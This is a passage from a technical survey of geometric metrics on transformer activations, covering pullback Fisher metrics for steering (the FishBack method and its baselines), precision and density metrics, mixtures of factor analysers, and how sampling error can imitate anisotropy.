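An investigator first fixes the prompt, the layer, the token position whose activation will move, and the readout. *FishBack*, which builds a steering method on G, uses only the next-token prediction at the same position. In a middle layer, the investigator can also include predictions at later positions. The KL divergence between two distributions over a two-token continuation is the divergence for the first token plus the divergence for the second, averaged over first tokens drawn from the original model. The metric for the continuation is therefore a sum of pullback metrics, averaged in the same way. For example, after "sat down at", a step that changes the coming noun from "piano" to "microscope" has almost no length under the first term but may be long under the later terms.

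Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, fix one target prediction and let the activations at all earlier positions vary. The part of G for each position shows how much that token matters to the target. It is zero for any token that has no path to the target through the remaining layers.

A Jacobian-vector product multiplies the Jacobian J by one chosen vector v. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 768 dimensions, 768 of these products, one per coordinate, give the whole of J. For Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 dimensions, building J this way takes too much computation to repeat at every steering step. Most uses of G need only the product Gv, though, and *FishBack* computes that in three stages without forming J or G. It first runs the remaining layers from h + εv and from h − εv, with ε = 0.0001, and divides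 the difference between the results by 2ε to get Jv. It then multiplies Jv by H, using only the 1,000 most likely tokens. Finally, it multiplies the result by J' using a backward pass, the operation that computes gradients in training.

The same product gives the largest eigenvalues of G. *FishBack* applies G to 70 random vectors, diagonalises G within the span of the results, and keeps 50 directions. This takes 140 products, or about 280 partial forward passes.

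Many of the remaining eigenvalues will be zero or close to it. Mabrok (2026) points out in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* that the rank of the Fisher matrix at the final layer cannot exceed the number of dimensions or the number of tokens minus one. Approximations lower the rank further. An approximation that uses 1,000 tokens has rank at most 999, so at least 3,097 of the 4,096 directions in an 8B model get zero length whatever the network does. Testing whether a direction is really null requires taking a step along it and computing the change in the full prediction.

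Some null directions are real, and following them from point to point traces out a set of activations that all give the same prediction. Mudarisov and colleagues picture the activation space as divided into such sets. Under G, the distance between any two activations in a set is zero even if their values differ greatly, so G alone can't serve as a metric on the whole space. Mabrok addresses this by measuring only steps along the surface on which natural activations lie, and requiring G to give each of those steps a positive length. This works if the surface has few dimensions and none of its directions is null, but the surface must also be estimated.

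### Regularising the inverse

Steering requires the inverse of G, so we first add a small multiple α of the identity, as in dual steering. Suppose G is diag(100, 1, 0.0001) and we want to solve Gv = q for q = (1, 1, 1). With α = 0.01, the solution is about (0.01, 0.99, 99), almost entirely along the third axis. With α = 1, it is about (0.01, 0.5, 1). The third entry drops from a hundred times the second to twice the second, although neither the model nor the concept has changed. The simplest way to check whether a result depends on the regulariser is to repeat the calculation with α ten times larger and ten times smaller.

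A fixed α also breaks the invariance that motivated the metric. Doubling every activation divides G by four, so a fixed α becomes four times as large relative to G. *FishBack* avoids this by setting α to the median positive eigenvalue, which rescales with G. But it takes the median over different sets of eigenvalues in different models. In GPT-2 Small it uses the full spectrum, which falls by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. In the 8B models it uses the 50 retained eigenvalues, the largest of which is between 2,900 and 120,000 times the smallest. The regularisation is therefore much stronger in the 8B models, relative to the largest eigenvalue, which makes it harder to compare the size of the metric's effect across models.

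### Checking predicted against actual KL

G describes infinitesimal steps, so one should compare ½v'Gv with the actual KL divergence for steps of increasing size. In the three-token example, a step of 0.01 along b has a predicted KL of 0.0033, which matches the actual value to that precision. For a step of 0.1, the prediction is 0.333 and the actual value is 0.309. For a step of 0.5, they are 8.3 and 3.9. All of this error comes from the softmax, because the rest of the network is linear. In a transformer, J also changes along the step.

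Mudarisov and colleagues ran this check on transformers, using held-out text from three standard collections. They used the model's undisturbed prediction as the reference and found that ½v'Gv predicted the KL well at moderate step sizes, where the change was large enough to measure. Agreement should therefore be poor when steps are too small, because of numerical noise, and when they are too large, because of nonlinearity.

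The results also depend on the reference prediction. When Mudarisov and colleagues measured the loss on the actual next token, the first-order term dominated and the quadratic term alone was a much weaker predictor. They prove that the matrix of second derivatives of the loss approaches G as the loss becomes small, but the first-order term remains. An investigator who tests G against the ordinary training loss could therefore wrongly conclude that it fails.

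They also compared steps of equal Euclidean length inside and outside the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors. At almost every layer, steps inside this space changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more than steps outside it, and the gap typically widened towards the output. This supports G as a description of local sensitivity for finite steps as well as infinitesimal ones.

G may still give a useful steering direction for steps that are too large for it to measure distance accurately. *FishBack* derives a radius within which the quadratic approximation is guaranteed to hold, then tests much longer steps in a synthetic softmax model where the exact answer can be computed. The median step was between 82 and 1,183 times the guaranteed radius, depending on the size of the model, but the cosine between the direction computed from G and the best direction was at least 0.997. However,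 the guarantee is very conservative, and a synthetic model is weak evidence about a transformer.

### Steering with the pullback metric

Suppose a probe β gives a concept score β'λ at the final layer. A step v at the earlier layer changes the score by about q'v, where q = J'β. *FishBack* looks for the step that minimises ½v'Gv while changing the score by a chosen amount. At the minimum, Gv must be a multiple of q, so the step is a multiple of G⁻¹q. At the final layer J is the identity, so G⁻¹q becomes the dual steering step H⁻¹β.

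Replacing G with the identity makes the step point along q. For G = diag(4, 1) and q = (1, 1), the Euclidean step that changes the score by one is (0.5, 0.5), with a predicted KL of 0.625. The best step is (0.2, 0.8), with a predicted KL of 0.4, so ignoring the metric makes the predicted KL 1.56 times as large. For q = (1, 0), the two steps are identical and the metric makes no difference. The ratio of the two KLs depends on how q is spread over directions with different eigenvalues. If the condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, this ratio can't exceed (κ + 1)²/(4κ), which is the value reached in the first example.

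*FishBack* tested the method on the three verb concepts from the dual steering experiments (changing "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran"). For each concept, it used a similar rule to choose contexts from web text, 50 for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B and 100 for Qwen3-8B. It steered at layers 3, 6, 9 and 11 of GPT-2 Small, layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama, and layers 6, 18 and 27 of Qwen.

Each method had to bring the target form's share of the probability on the verb pairs to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Off-target KL is the KL divergence between the predictions before and after steering, with each prediction restricted to tokens outside the pairs and rescaled to sum to one. A comparison counts only if both methods reached the target in the same context.

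Among the baselines, CAA adds the difference between the average activations of two sets of examples, and ActAdd does the same with a single pair of prompts. ITI uses probes on attention heads, ReFT trains its edit, and Representation Surgery fits an affine map. The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target KL to *FishBack*'s and, in brackets, the share of comparisons that *FishBack* won.

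| Compared with | GPT-2 Small, all four layers | Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
| ITI | 2.01 (80%) | 3.08 (78%) | 3.61 (88%) |
| ReFT | 2.67 (87%) | 2.20 (71%) | 1.93 (70%) |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (81%) | 2.75 (77%) | 2.11 (75%) |
| Euclidean ablation | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
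| Best baseline for each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

The Euclidean ablation is the most informative row. It keeps the probe, the calibration and the repeated small steps, and only replaces G with the identity. The other baselines differ from *FishBack* in how they find the concept direction as well as in the metric, so their ratios mix the two effects. On GPT-2 Small, the metric accounts for a factor of only 1.30, which suggests that most of the 6.52 against ActAdd comes from a better concept direction. (The two ratios rest on different cases, and ActAdd reached fewer than 15% of the targets at layers 3 and 6.)

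On Qwen, the ablation did worse than CAA, ReFT and Representation Surgery when each was compared with *FishBack*. A plausible reason is that a difference of average activations is already a steering vector, whereas q is a probe, so treating the space as Euclidean harms q more. The Qwen ratio of 2.45 also covers only 165 comparisons in which both the ablation and *FishBack* succeeded. The ablation reached 23 to 36% of the targets on Qwen, compared with 68 to 75% for *FishBack*.

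*FishBack* fixes the angle between each step and q, at 60 degrees in the 8B models and about 73 degrees in GPT-2 Small, and uses the metric only to decide which way to turn from q. It doesn't apply G⁻¹q exactly because that direction could have so small a component along q that reaching the target took impractically large steps. In the 8B models, the regularised inverse typically gave directions only 30 to 47 degrees from q, so the applied steps turned further than the calculated ones. The ablation is good evidence that the metric identifies a useful direction in which to turn, but it doesn't test whether the theorem gives the right amount of turning.

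### The weak results in deep layers

The advantage over the ablation is mostly no longer significant at layer 24 of Llama and layer 27 of Qwen, about three quarters of the way through each network. *FishBack* tested 18 combinations of concept and comparison method at each of these layers, and after correction for multiple testing, only one is significant for Llama and two for Qwen. At the middle layers, 10 of 18 are significant for Llama and all 18 for Qwen.

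*FishBack* offers two explanations. One is that G has a lower condition number in these layers, which lowers the limit on the gain. This doesn't fit the numbers well. Llama's condition number is about 4,000 at layer 16 and 3,900 at layer 24, yet the advantage disappears only at layer 24. Even Qwen's lowest condition number, 2,900, allows a gain of more than 700, so the limit can't explain the loss of a gain of about 2.

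The other explanation is that the gain depends on where the concept direction lies relative to the eigenvectors. *FishBack* computed a rough measure of this for each case. Its rank correlation with the gain was near zero at the earliest layers and reached 0.50 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen at the deepest. This explanation fits better, but the fixed angle may also contribute. The calculated directions at these two layers were only about 35 and 30 degrees from q, yet the applied steps still turned by 60 degrees. Rerunning the deepest layers with the calculated angle would separate the two effects.

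GPT-2 Small shows the opposite trend with depth. The advantage is most consistent at layer 11, where all 18 combinations are significant. The correlation there is −0.41, although it is based on only 28 cases. *FishBack* does not explain why the trend differs.

### What "97% non-Euclidean" means

*FishBack* reports that G in GPT-2 Small deviates from the closest multiple of the identity by more than 97% at every layer. The current version uses the relative Frobenius norm, which is based on the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An earlier version gave the same 97% in the spectral norm, which for a symmetric matrix is the size of the largest eigenvalue. In the spectral norm, the closest multiple is halfway between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and the deviation from it is at most 50%. The earlier figure must therefore refer to some other multiple, such as the average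 eigenvalue.

The earlier version also reported that off-target KL was 1.3 to 2.5 times lower than with Euclidean gradient ascent. That range is for GPT-2 alone, and it is only by coincidence that it resembles the current range of 1.30 to 2.45, which spans three models.

In the Frobenius norm, the deviation is √(1 − r/d), where d is the number of dimensions and r is the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, r is k. A deviation of 97% means that r is about 6% of d. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the measured deviations imply that r is between roughly 6 and 34.

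Both versions also give an effective dimension of 2 to 17% of the space. The current version defines this through the entropy of the eigenvalues, which gives small eigenvalues more weight, and finds medians from 18 directions at layer 3 to 131 at layer 11. By the other definition, the same matrices occupy 1 to 4% of the space. Mudarisov and colleagues use the participation ratio and also find that it rises with depth but stays far below the number of dimensions. For the 8B models, *FishBack* reports an entropy-based dimension of 3 to 6 out of 4,096, calculated within the 50 retained directions.

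These figures describe anisotropy, not curvature. A constant metric on 100 dimensions with 5 eigenvalues of 1 and 95 very close to zero is flat, like any constant metric, yet it deviates from Euclidean by 97% at every point. *FishBack* describes G as far from flat, but uses "flat" to mean that steps of equal size have the same length under G in every direction. The measured dimension also differs between prompts (at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the middle half of the contexts range from 39 to 152), which suggests that G varies from place to place. That variation doesn't establish curvature, because the metric of a flat plane also varies from place to place when written in polar coordinates.

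Curvature depends on how the metric changes around a point, so it can't be determined from a matrix measured only at that point. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) proves something similar for changes to a network's weights. It constructs a family of models that have the same predictions and the same Fisher matrix at a reference point but differ in local curvature and in how two changes interact.

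Measuring how G changes may be difficult in practice. For the 8B models, *FishBack* computed J once, at the starting activation, and kept it for all 30 steps. Recomputing J at each step took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results, because the noise in the new estimates outweighed the benefit of updating J. Estimating curvature requires second derivatives of G, which amplify this kind of noise. A later section takes up the separate mathematical question of whether the pullback preserves the curvature of the final layer.

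### Leaving out the Jacobian

Using H itself at an earlier layer avoids computing J, the most computationally demanding step, but leaves out the effect of the layers above. H would describe sensitivity correctly there if the unembedding vectors were applied directly to that layer. *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026) studies H at intermediate layers and reports that it is better conditioned when the architecture separates the residual stream into one stream for tokens and another for context. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) introduced this design. Better conditioning matters because the dual steering step requires the inverse of H.

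*FishBack* measured the effect of the omission by steering with the final layer's H instead of G at each earlier layer, keeping everything else the same. Off-target KL was 1.35 to 2.72 times as high with H as with G on GPT-2 Small, and 1.41 to 3.56 times as high on Qwen. The comparison is inconclusive for Llama because H reached only 22 to 37% of the targets, and both methods reached all four targets in only 5 to 18 cases per layer.

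In the 8B models, the direction from H was nearly parallel to q, with a median cosine between 0.90 and 0.95, so using H was almost the same as using no metric. On GPT-2 Small, H did change the direction, but the Euclidean ablation had less off-target KL at three of the four layers. A well-conditioned H in a middle layer may therefore be easy to invert and still give poor steering directions. H may work better in dual-stream models, which none of these tests used.

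### Metrics from a trained encoder

Riemannian Mean Pooling, the method in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, takes its metric from a trained encoder instead. The encoder compresses each token vector from BERT's ninth layer into 64 numbers, from which a kernel formula can reconstruct the vector. At each token, the method computes the 64-by-64 matrix JJ', where J is now the encoder's Jacobian, adds a small multiple of the identity, and inverts the result. It then averages these inverses over the sentence, using a mean suited to positive definite matrices, and gives the average to a linear classifier.

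The method beat ordinary averaging of token vectors on three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a commonsense statement is true, and whether one sentence follows from another. On a fact-checking set built so that the claims alone give no clue to the answer, it stayed at chance, as it should. But an encoder with random weights already beat ordinary averaging, and training it added 1.7 to 2.2 points of AUC. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, and chance is 50. According to the paper, the gain comes mainly from the way the method averages the matrices, not from learned structure.

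That conclusion seems right, and the random encoder also limits what we can learn about BERT from the result. If the encoder were linear, its Jacobian would be the same at every token and the matrices would carry no information about the sentence. All the signal therefore comes from how the Jacobian varies with the encoder's input. With random weights, this variation reflects an arbitrary nonlinear function of BERT's vectors. The classifier also receives 2,080 numbers per sentence, the independent entries of a symmetric 64-by-64 matrix, compared with 768 for ordinary averaging. A fairer baseline would give the classifier 2,080 nonlinear features that have no geometric interpretation.

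The encoder is trained to reconstruct the token vectors, so its metric has no direct connection to BERT's predictions. A direction along which token vectors vary a lot, but which has no effect on the output, can have a large length under such a metric and almost none under G. An encoder metric is therefore a poor substitute for G for predicting how the model will respond to an intervention.

### How the readout limits the result

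G also depends on the choice of output, such as the eight outcomes that Wurgaft and colleagues used for weekdays. To measure this dependence, one can compute G for the same activation with several readouts, such as different numbers of tokens or predictions at later positions, and compare the leading eigenvectors.

The choice matters more for steering, because G⁻¹q gives more weight to directions that are short under G. If G measures only effects on the next token, these include directions that later tokens depend on. In the piano and microscope example, a step could satisfy the constraint on the verb form and also change the coming noun, while adding almost nothing to its length under G.

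*FishBack*'s main measure, off-target KL, would miss such a change because it covers the same next-token prediction as G. *FishBack* could even score better than the Euclidean ablation while disturbing the rest of the sentence more. To rule this out, one could let the model continue from both steered activations and compare the KL divergence over the following tokens, or compute G from the continuation.

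## Estimating a metric from the activations alone

A pullback metric requires a readout and a Jacobian. An investigator can estimate a metric without either by running the model on a large body of text, recording the activations at one layer, and measuring how they vary. This metric reflects how unusual a step is given that variation. It may not match how much the step changes the model's prediction.

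### The precision matrix as a metric

Suppose the activations have covariance matrix Σ. The Mahalanobis distance between x and y is the square root of (x − y)'Σ⁻¹(x − y), which in effect measures each direction in standard deviations. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 9 and 1, the steps (3, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1. The metric is the precision matrix Σ⁻¹, and it makes a step along a high-variance direction shorter than an equal-sized step along a low-variance one.

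If you multiply every activation by an invertible matrix A, the covariance becomes AΣA' and every Mahalanobis distance stays the same. The tenfold stretch that changed the Euclidean nearest neighbours in the first section therefore does not change these distances. A single precision matrix for the whole space is a constant metric, so it is flat.

The precision matrix is also a Fisher metric, but for distributions of activations rather than tokens. Nielsen (2023), in *A numerical approximation method for the Fisher-Rao distance between multivariate normal distributions*, gives the squared length of a small change in a Gaussian distribution as

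dμ'Σ⁻¹dμ + ½ tr((Σ⁻¹dΣ)²),

where dμ is the change in the mean, dΣ is the change in the covariance, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the covariance is fixed, the second term vanishes and the Fisher metric on the mean is exactly the precision matrix. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is half their squared Mahalanobis distance, for steps of any size.

If the covariance can change along the path, the full Fisher distance is shorter than the Mahalanobis distance, because the path can go through wider Gaussians. For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 3, the Mahalanobis distance is 3, but Nielsen gives the full Fisher distance as 2.61.

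This metric measures how easily one could tell, from sampled activations, that the whole cloud had shifted by v. The prediction metric measures how easily one could tell, from sampled tokens, that a single activation had moved by v. (The causal inner product is a precision matrix too, but of unembedding vectors.)

The precision metric also explains why steering with a difference of average activations, a common method, works as well as it does. Suppose the activations with and without a concept form two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance Σ, and their means differ by m. The best linear probe for the concept is then Σ⁻¹m. Under the precision metric, the shortest step that changes the score of a probe β by a given amount is a multiple of Σβ, which for this probe is a multiple of m. Steering along m therefore already takes the shortest step under this metric, provided that the two clouds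 have roughly the same shape.

### From one covariance to local ones

A single covariance matrix describes an ellipsoid, which poorly fits activations that lie around a loop, as those for the weekdays do. The direction that runs along the loop at Monday runs across it about two days later. A local metric uses only the activations near h. *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) computes the covariance of a point's neighbourhood and uses its inverse as the metric there. The covariance's leading eigenvectors, found by local principal component analysis, approximate the tangent space, which is the flat space that best fits the data near the point. Under the inverse, steps along the surface are short and steps off it are long.

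Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2016), in *A Locally Adaptive Normal Distribution*, let every data point contribute, with a weight that falls off with distance. Their metric at h is a diagonal matrix whose entry for coordinate j is

1 / (Σₙ wₙ(xₙⱼ − hⱼ)² + ρ), where wₙ = exp(−|xₙ − h|²/2σ²).

Here σ sets the size of the neighbourhood and ρ prevents division by zero. The off-diagonal entries are left out to save computation and reduce overfitting. This makes the metric depend on the choice of axes, so even a rotation of the residual stream can change it.

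The weights in this formula don't have to add up to one, so they all vanish far from the activations. The metric's entries then rise to 1/ρ, which makes the measured length of a step there large. If the weights were rescaled to add up to one, the weighted sum would approach the squared distance to the nearest activations, and the measured length of a step would shrink with distance from the data.

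Using nearest neighbours can have the opposite effect within the data. Suppose the activations near h evenly fill a k-dimensional surface, and the neighbourhood has radius r. The variance along each direction in the surface is then r²/(k + 2), whatever the model computes, so the local precision matrix within the surface is the Euclidean metric multiplied by (k + 2)/r². With a fixed number of neighbours, r is small where activations are dense, which makes steps there long. The formula of Arvanitidis and colleagues also inverts a local covariance, but it makes those steps short.

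### Mixtures of factor analysers in two language models

A full covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million independent entries, which is too many to estimate separately for thousands of neighbourhoods. Factor analysis reduces the number by assuming that most of the correlation comes from a few hidden factors. A mixture of factor analysers divides the space into regions and gives each region its own factors. An activation in region k is

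x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε,

where μₖ is the region's centre, z contains a few independent standard Gaussian numbers, and ε is independent noise in each coordinate. The columns of Wₖ are the loadings, the directions in which activations in that region mainly vary. The region's covariance is Cₖ = WₖWₖ' + Ψ, where Ψ is the diagonal covariance of the noise.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted twelve of these mixtures to residual-stream activations from layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten loadings per region and one Ψ shared by all regions. Each fit used 100 million activations from The Pile, a large text collection. They placed the initial centres with K-means, a clustering method, and adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to maximise the likelihood of the activations.

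Some of the resulting regions are narrow, such as one for the token "National", and others cover a broad theme, such as film genres. In the film region, one loading separates television and sitcoms, and another separates detective and spy stories. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label a sample of regions from each fit. As the number of regions grew, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even at 32,000. They suggest that differences in normalisation and attention may contribute. Loadings tracked syntax more often in narrow regions and meaning more often in broad ones. This finding is less certain because human annotators agreed only weakly on the labels for loadings (a kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The annotators agreed perfectly on which regions were broad or narrow, but on only 29 examples.

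Concepts often extend over several regions. Of 670 regions from the fits with 8,000, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest regions, and 20% shared a theme with all three. A count for randomly chosen regions would make these figures easier to interpret.

For the localisation tests, Shafran and colleagues trained smaller mixtures on the benchmark's own data. These tests aim to find the part of an activation that encodes one variable, so that replacing it changes the model's answer accordingly. In RAVEL, the variable is a fact about an entity, such as its continent. In MCQA, it is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy for Gemma. Sparse autoencoders, the usual unsupervised method, express an activation as a sum of a few directions from one large learned dictionary. DAS is supervised.

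| Method | Continent | Language | Country | MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 70.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 77.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 71.7 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 64.9 |
| Mixture, centres only | 86 | 64 | 59 | 39 |
| Full mixture | 85.7 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 80.2 |
| DAS | 84.2 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 92.0 |

The loadings matter a great deal on MCQA but add almost nothing on RAVEL, where the centres alone do as well. Shafran and colleagues also fitted a single factor analyser to the whole space, which matched the mixture on RAVEL but reached only 35% on MCQA. They take this as evidence that local structure is necessary. But principal components are also a single global set of directions, and they reached 77.9% on Gemma and beat the mixture on Llama, 74.3% to 70.5%. The single factor analyser had no more factors than one region of the mixture, so it may have failed because it had too few directions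 rather than because they were global.

In the steering tests, they moved an activation partway towards a region's centre and had GPT-4o-mini rate the text for fluency and how well it expressed the region's theme. The median combined score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8. The gain came from expressing the theme, since Gemma's fluency was somewhat lower (0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.97 to 1.00). Prompting and a supervised steering method still did better. These tests use only the centres, so they are evidence that position in activation space matters, but not evidence about the local covariances.

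### Reading a metric off the mixture

The local precision matrix follows from the fitted parameters by a standard identity:

Cₖ⁻¹ = Ψ⁻¹ − Ψ⁻¹Wₖ(I + Wₖ'Ψ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹Wₖ'Ψ⁻¹.

Apart from the diagonal Ψ, the only matrix to invert is ten by ten. In a three-dimensional example with one loading (3, 0, 0) and Ψ equal to the identity, the covariance is diag(10, 1, 1) and the precision matrix is diag(0.1, 1, 1). Under the metric given by this precision matrix, a unit step along the loading has a tenth of the squared length of a unit step along either of the other two axes.

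Shafran and colleagues don't treat Cₖ⁻¹ as a metric on the space. Their fitting procedure evaluates Gaussian likelihoods, which contain Mahalanobis distances to the centres, but they find neighbouring regions by the Euclidean distance between centres.

A metric built from each region's precision matrix would need a rule for points between regions. The mixture gives the probability that an activation h belongs to each region, so one option is to average the precision matrices with these probabilities as weights. Another is to average the covariances with the same weights and then invert. The two rules can give different lengths. Halfway between regions with covariances diag(10, 1) and diag(1, 10), a unit step along either axis has a squared length of 0.55 under the first rule and 0.18 under the second. In thousands of dimensions, the probabilities also tend to jump from nearly 0 to nearly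 1 over a short distance, so the metric could change abruptly at the boundaries, more because of the mixture than because of the neural network.

The shared Ψ is a larger limitation. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, each region has a 4,086-dimensional set of directions whose lengths depend only on Ψ, so the metric can differ between two regions in at most twenty independent directions, regardless of the activations. On 10 million Wikipedia activations, replacing each activation with the nearest K-means centre gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of the mixture. This suggests that the ten loadings account for only about a quarter to a third of the variation within a region. The model treats the rest as noise with the same covariance everywhere.

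### The density metric

A density metric uses how common activations are near a point and ignores the shape of their distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues define it as

G(h) = (αp(h) + β)⁻¹ I,

where p(h) is the density of activations up to a constant factor, and α and β are positive constants. They offer this formula as the geometry behind their activation manifolds, although they didn't use it to fit them.

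The formula follows Bethune, Vigouroux and colleagues (2025), who estimate p with an energy-based model in *Follow the Energy, Find the Path*. The model is a network trained to output a number E(h) that is low where data are common, so that exp(−E(h)) is proportional to the density. They choose α and β so that the metric is approximately the identity on the data and 1,000 times the identity in sparse regions, which makes a step in a sparse region about 32 times as long as the same step on the data. They also propose a metric that multiplies the identity by αE(h) + β, which responds more strongly to changes in density along the data.

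Both versions multiply the identity by a single number, so at a given point, steps of equal Euclidean size have the same length in every direction. Suppose the activations form a narrow ridge and h lies on top of it. A very short step along the ridge has the same length as an equally short step off its side. The two directions differ only over longer paths, because a path off the ridge enters a region where the metric makes every step longer. A local precision matrix distinguishes the two directions at h itself. The density metric can therefore help choose a path between two distant activations, but it can't be used to compare directions at a single point. It also depends on the choice of coordinates, as the Euclidean metric does, because it only rescales the identity matrix.

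### How sampling error imitates anisotropy

Suppose the true covariance in d dimensions is the identity, so all its eigenvalues are 1, and we estimate it from n independent Gaussian samples. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, implies that the estimated eigenvalues spread from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))².

| Samples per dimension | Samples for d = 4,096 | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Ratio |
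|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,192 | 0.09 | 2.9 | 34 |
| 10 | 40,960 | 0.47 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 409,600 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

With twice as many samples as dimensions, the estimated metric makes some unit steps 34 times as long as others in squared length, even when the true variance is the same in every direction. Inverting the sample covariance matrix gives the smallest eigenvalues the most influence, and sampling error distorts these most in relative terms. Nielsen also warns of severe errors in distances computed from sample covariances in high dimensions.

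With fewer samples than dimensions, the sample covariance has no inverse. If we invert it only within the span of the data, the resulting metric usually places all the samples exactly the same distance apart, as the causal inner product did with the three tokens. A neighbourhood of 100 activations in 4,096 dimensions determines the metric along at most 99 directions, and the regulariser sets lengths along the other 3,997.

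A simple check is to compute the eigenvectors from one half of the data and measure the variance along them in the other half. In the example above, the variances in the second half would all be close to 1, so the 34-fold difference would disappear. If the activations really are anisotropic, most of the difference should remain.

Shrinkage reduces the error by replacing the sample covariance S with (1 − s)S + stI, where t is the average eigenvalue and s is between 0 and 1. With s = 0.5, the eigenvalues in the example run from 0.54 to 1.96, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest falls from 34 to 3.6. But shrinkage can hide real differences. Suppose one direction in a 1,000-dimensional space has variance 100,000 and the rest have variance 1, as might happen in a residual stream with a few extreme coordinates. The average is then about 101, and even s = 0.1 raises the variance in the ordinary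 directions from 1 to about 11. Shrinking towards the identity also makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates again. Shrinking a local covariance towards the global covariance avoids this, because both change with the coordinates in the same way.

Held-out likelihood works well for choosing s, the number of factors, or the number of regions. This means fitting each version to part of the data and keeping the one that assigns the highest average log density to the rest. In the isotropic example with d = 4,096 and 8,192 samples, the sample covariance gives a log density per sample about 630 higher than the true covariance does on the training data, but about 1,420 lower on new data.

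Shafran and colleagues' held-out test measures reconstruction error, which is less useful for evaluating a metric. Low-variance directions contribute little to reconstruction error but get the most weight in a precision matrix, so a mixture can reconstruct activations well and still give a poor metric.

### Correlated tokens and neighbourhood size

The sample counts above assume independent samples, but tokens from one document share a topic, an author and often a language. Suppose a million tokens come from 1,000 documents of equal length, and any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.5 along some direction. The million tokens then estimate the variance in that direction only about as precisely as 4,000 independent samples would. Held-out data should therefore consist of whole documents, because an overfitted covariance can look accurate if tokens from one document fall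 on both sides of the split.

Correlation also affects neighbourhoods, because an activation's nearest neighbours may come from the same word in the same document. Even without this problem, dividing the data into many regions leaves few activations in each. Each fit uses 100 million activations, so 32,000 regions would have an average of 3,125 each. This is fewer than the number of dimensions in Llama's activations, so a full covariance matrix for a typical region would have no inverse.

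Larger neighbourhoods contain more samples but average over more of the data's curvature. On a circle of radius R, a short arc extending a distance r on each side of a point has about 15R²/r² times as much variance along the circle as across it. For R = 1, the ratio is 60 when r is 0.5 and 1,500 when r is 0.1. Shrinking the neighbourhood therefore makes the metric look more anisotropic, until the remaining variance across the circle is mostly noise. A reported anisotropy means little without the neighbourhood size, and the investigator should repeat the calculation at several sizes.

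Kernel weights are hard to tune in high dimensions. Nearly all pairs of independent samples from a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian with unit variance are between 87 and 94 apart, so a narrow kernel gives almost all the weight to one or two samples, and a wide kernel weights them all about equally. Activations have more structure than Gaussian samples, but Bethune and colleagues found that the metric of Arvanitidis and colleagues was still sensitive to kernel width. In the 1,024-dimensional space of an image model, its paths were only slightly better than straight lines.

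### Where activations and predictions disagree

Even a perfectly estimated precision matrix can differ from a pullback metric, because the variance along a direction doesn't determine how much moving in that direction changes the output. The table shows four uncorrelated directions in an invented example, with all lengths squared.

| Variance | Effect on the prediction | Unit step, precision metric | Unit step, pullback metric | Step of one standard deviation, pullback metric |
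|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | strong | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | weak | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1 | strong | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | weak | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A unit step along the direction that varies greatly but hardly affects the output is short under both metrics. The metrics give different results for this direction when we compare naturally occurring activations, because those differ by about one standard deviation in every direction. The Mahalanobis distance then counts this direction as much as any other, although the prediction barely changes along it. Even for unit steps, the precision metric is misleading along the first and last directions, since a step along the first is short but changes the prediction a lot, and a step along the last is long but changes almost nothing.

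A direction that has a weak effect on the next token may still matter for later ones, as in the piano and microscope example. When the two metrics disagree, the investigator should recompute the pullback with later tokens included in the readout before concluding that the variation doesn't affect the model's output.

Wurgaft and colleagues claim that the density and pullback metrics give approximately the same paths between concepts. This could be true even if the metrics differ at most points. A step that leaves the activation manifold in a direction that doesn't affect the readout is long under the density metric, but under the pullback metric it has only the small length that comes from the regulariser. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for pullback paths within the first 32 principal components of the activations, which excludes the low-variance directions where this disagreement is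 most likely to appear.

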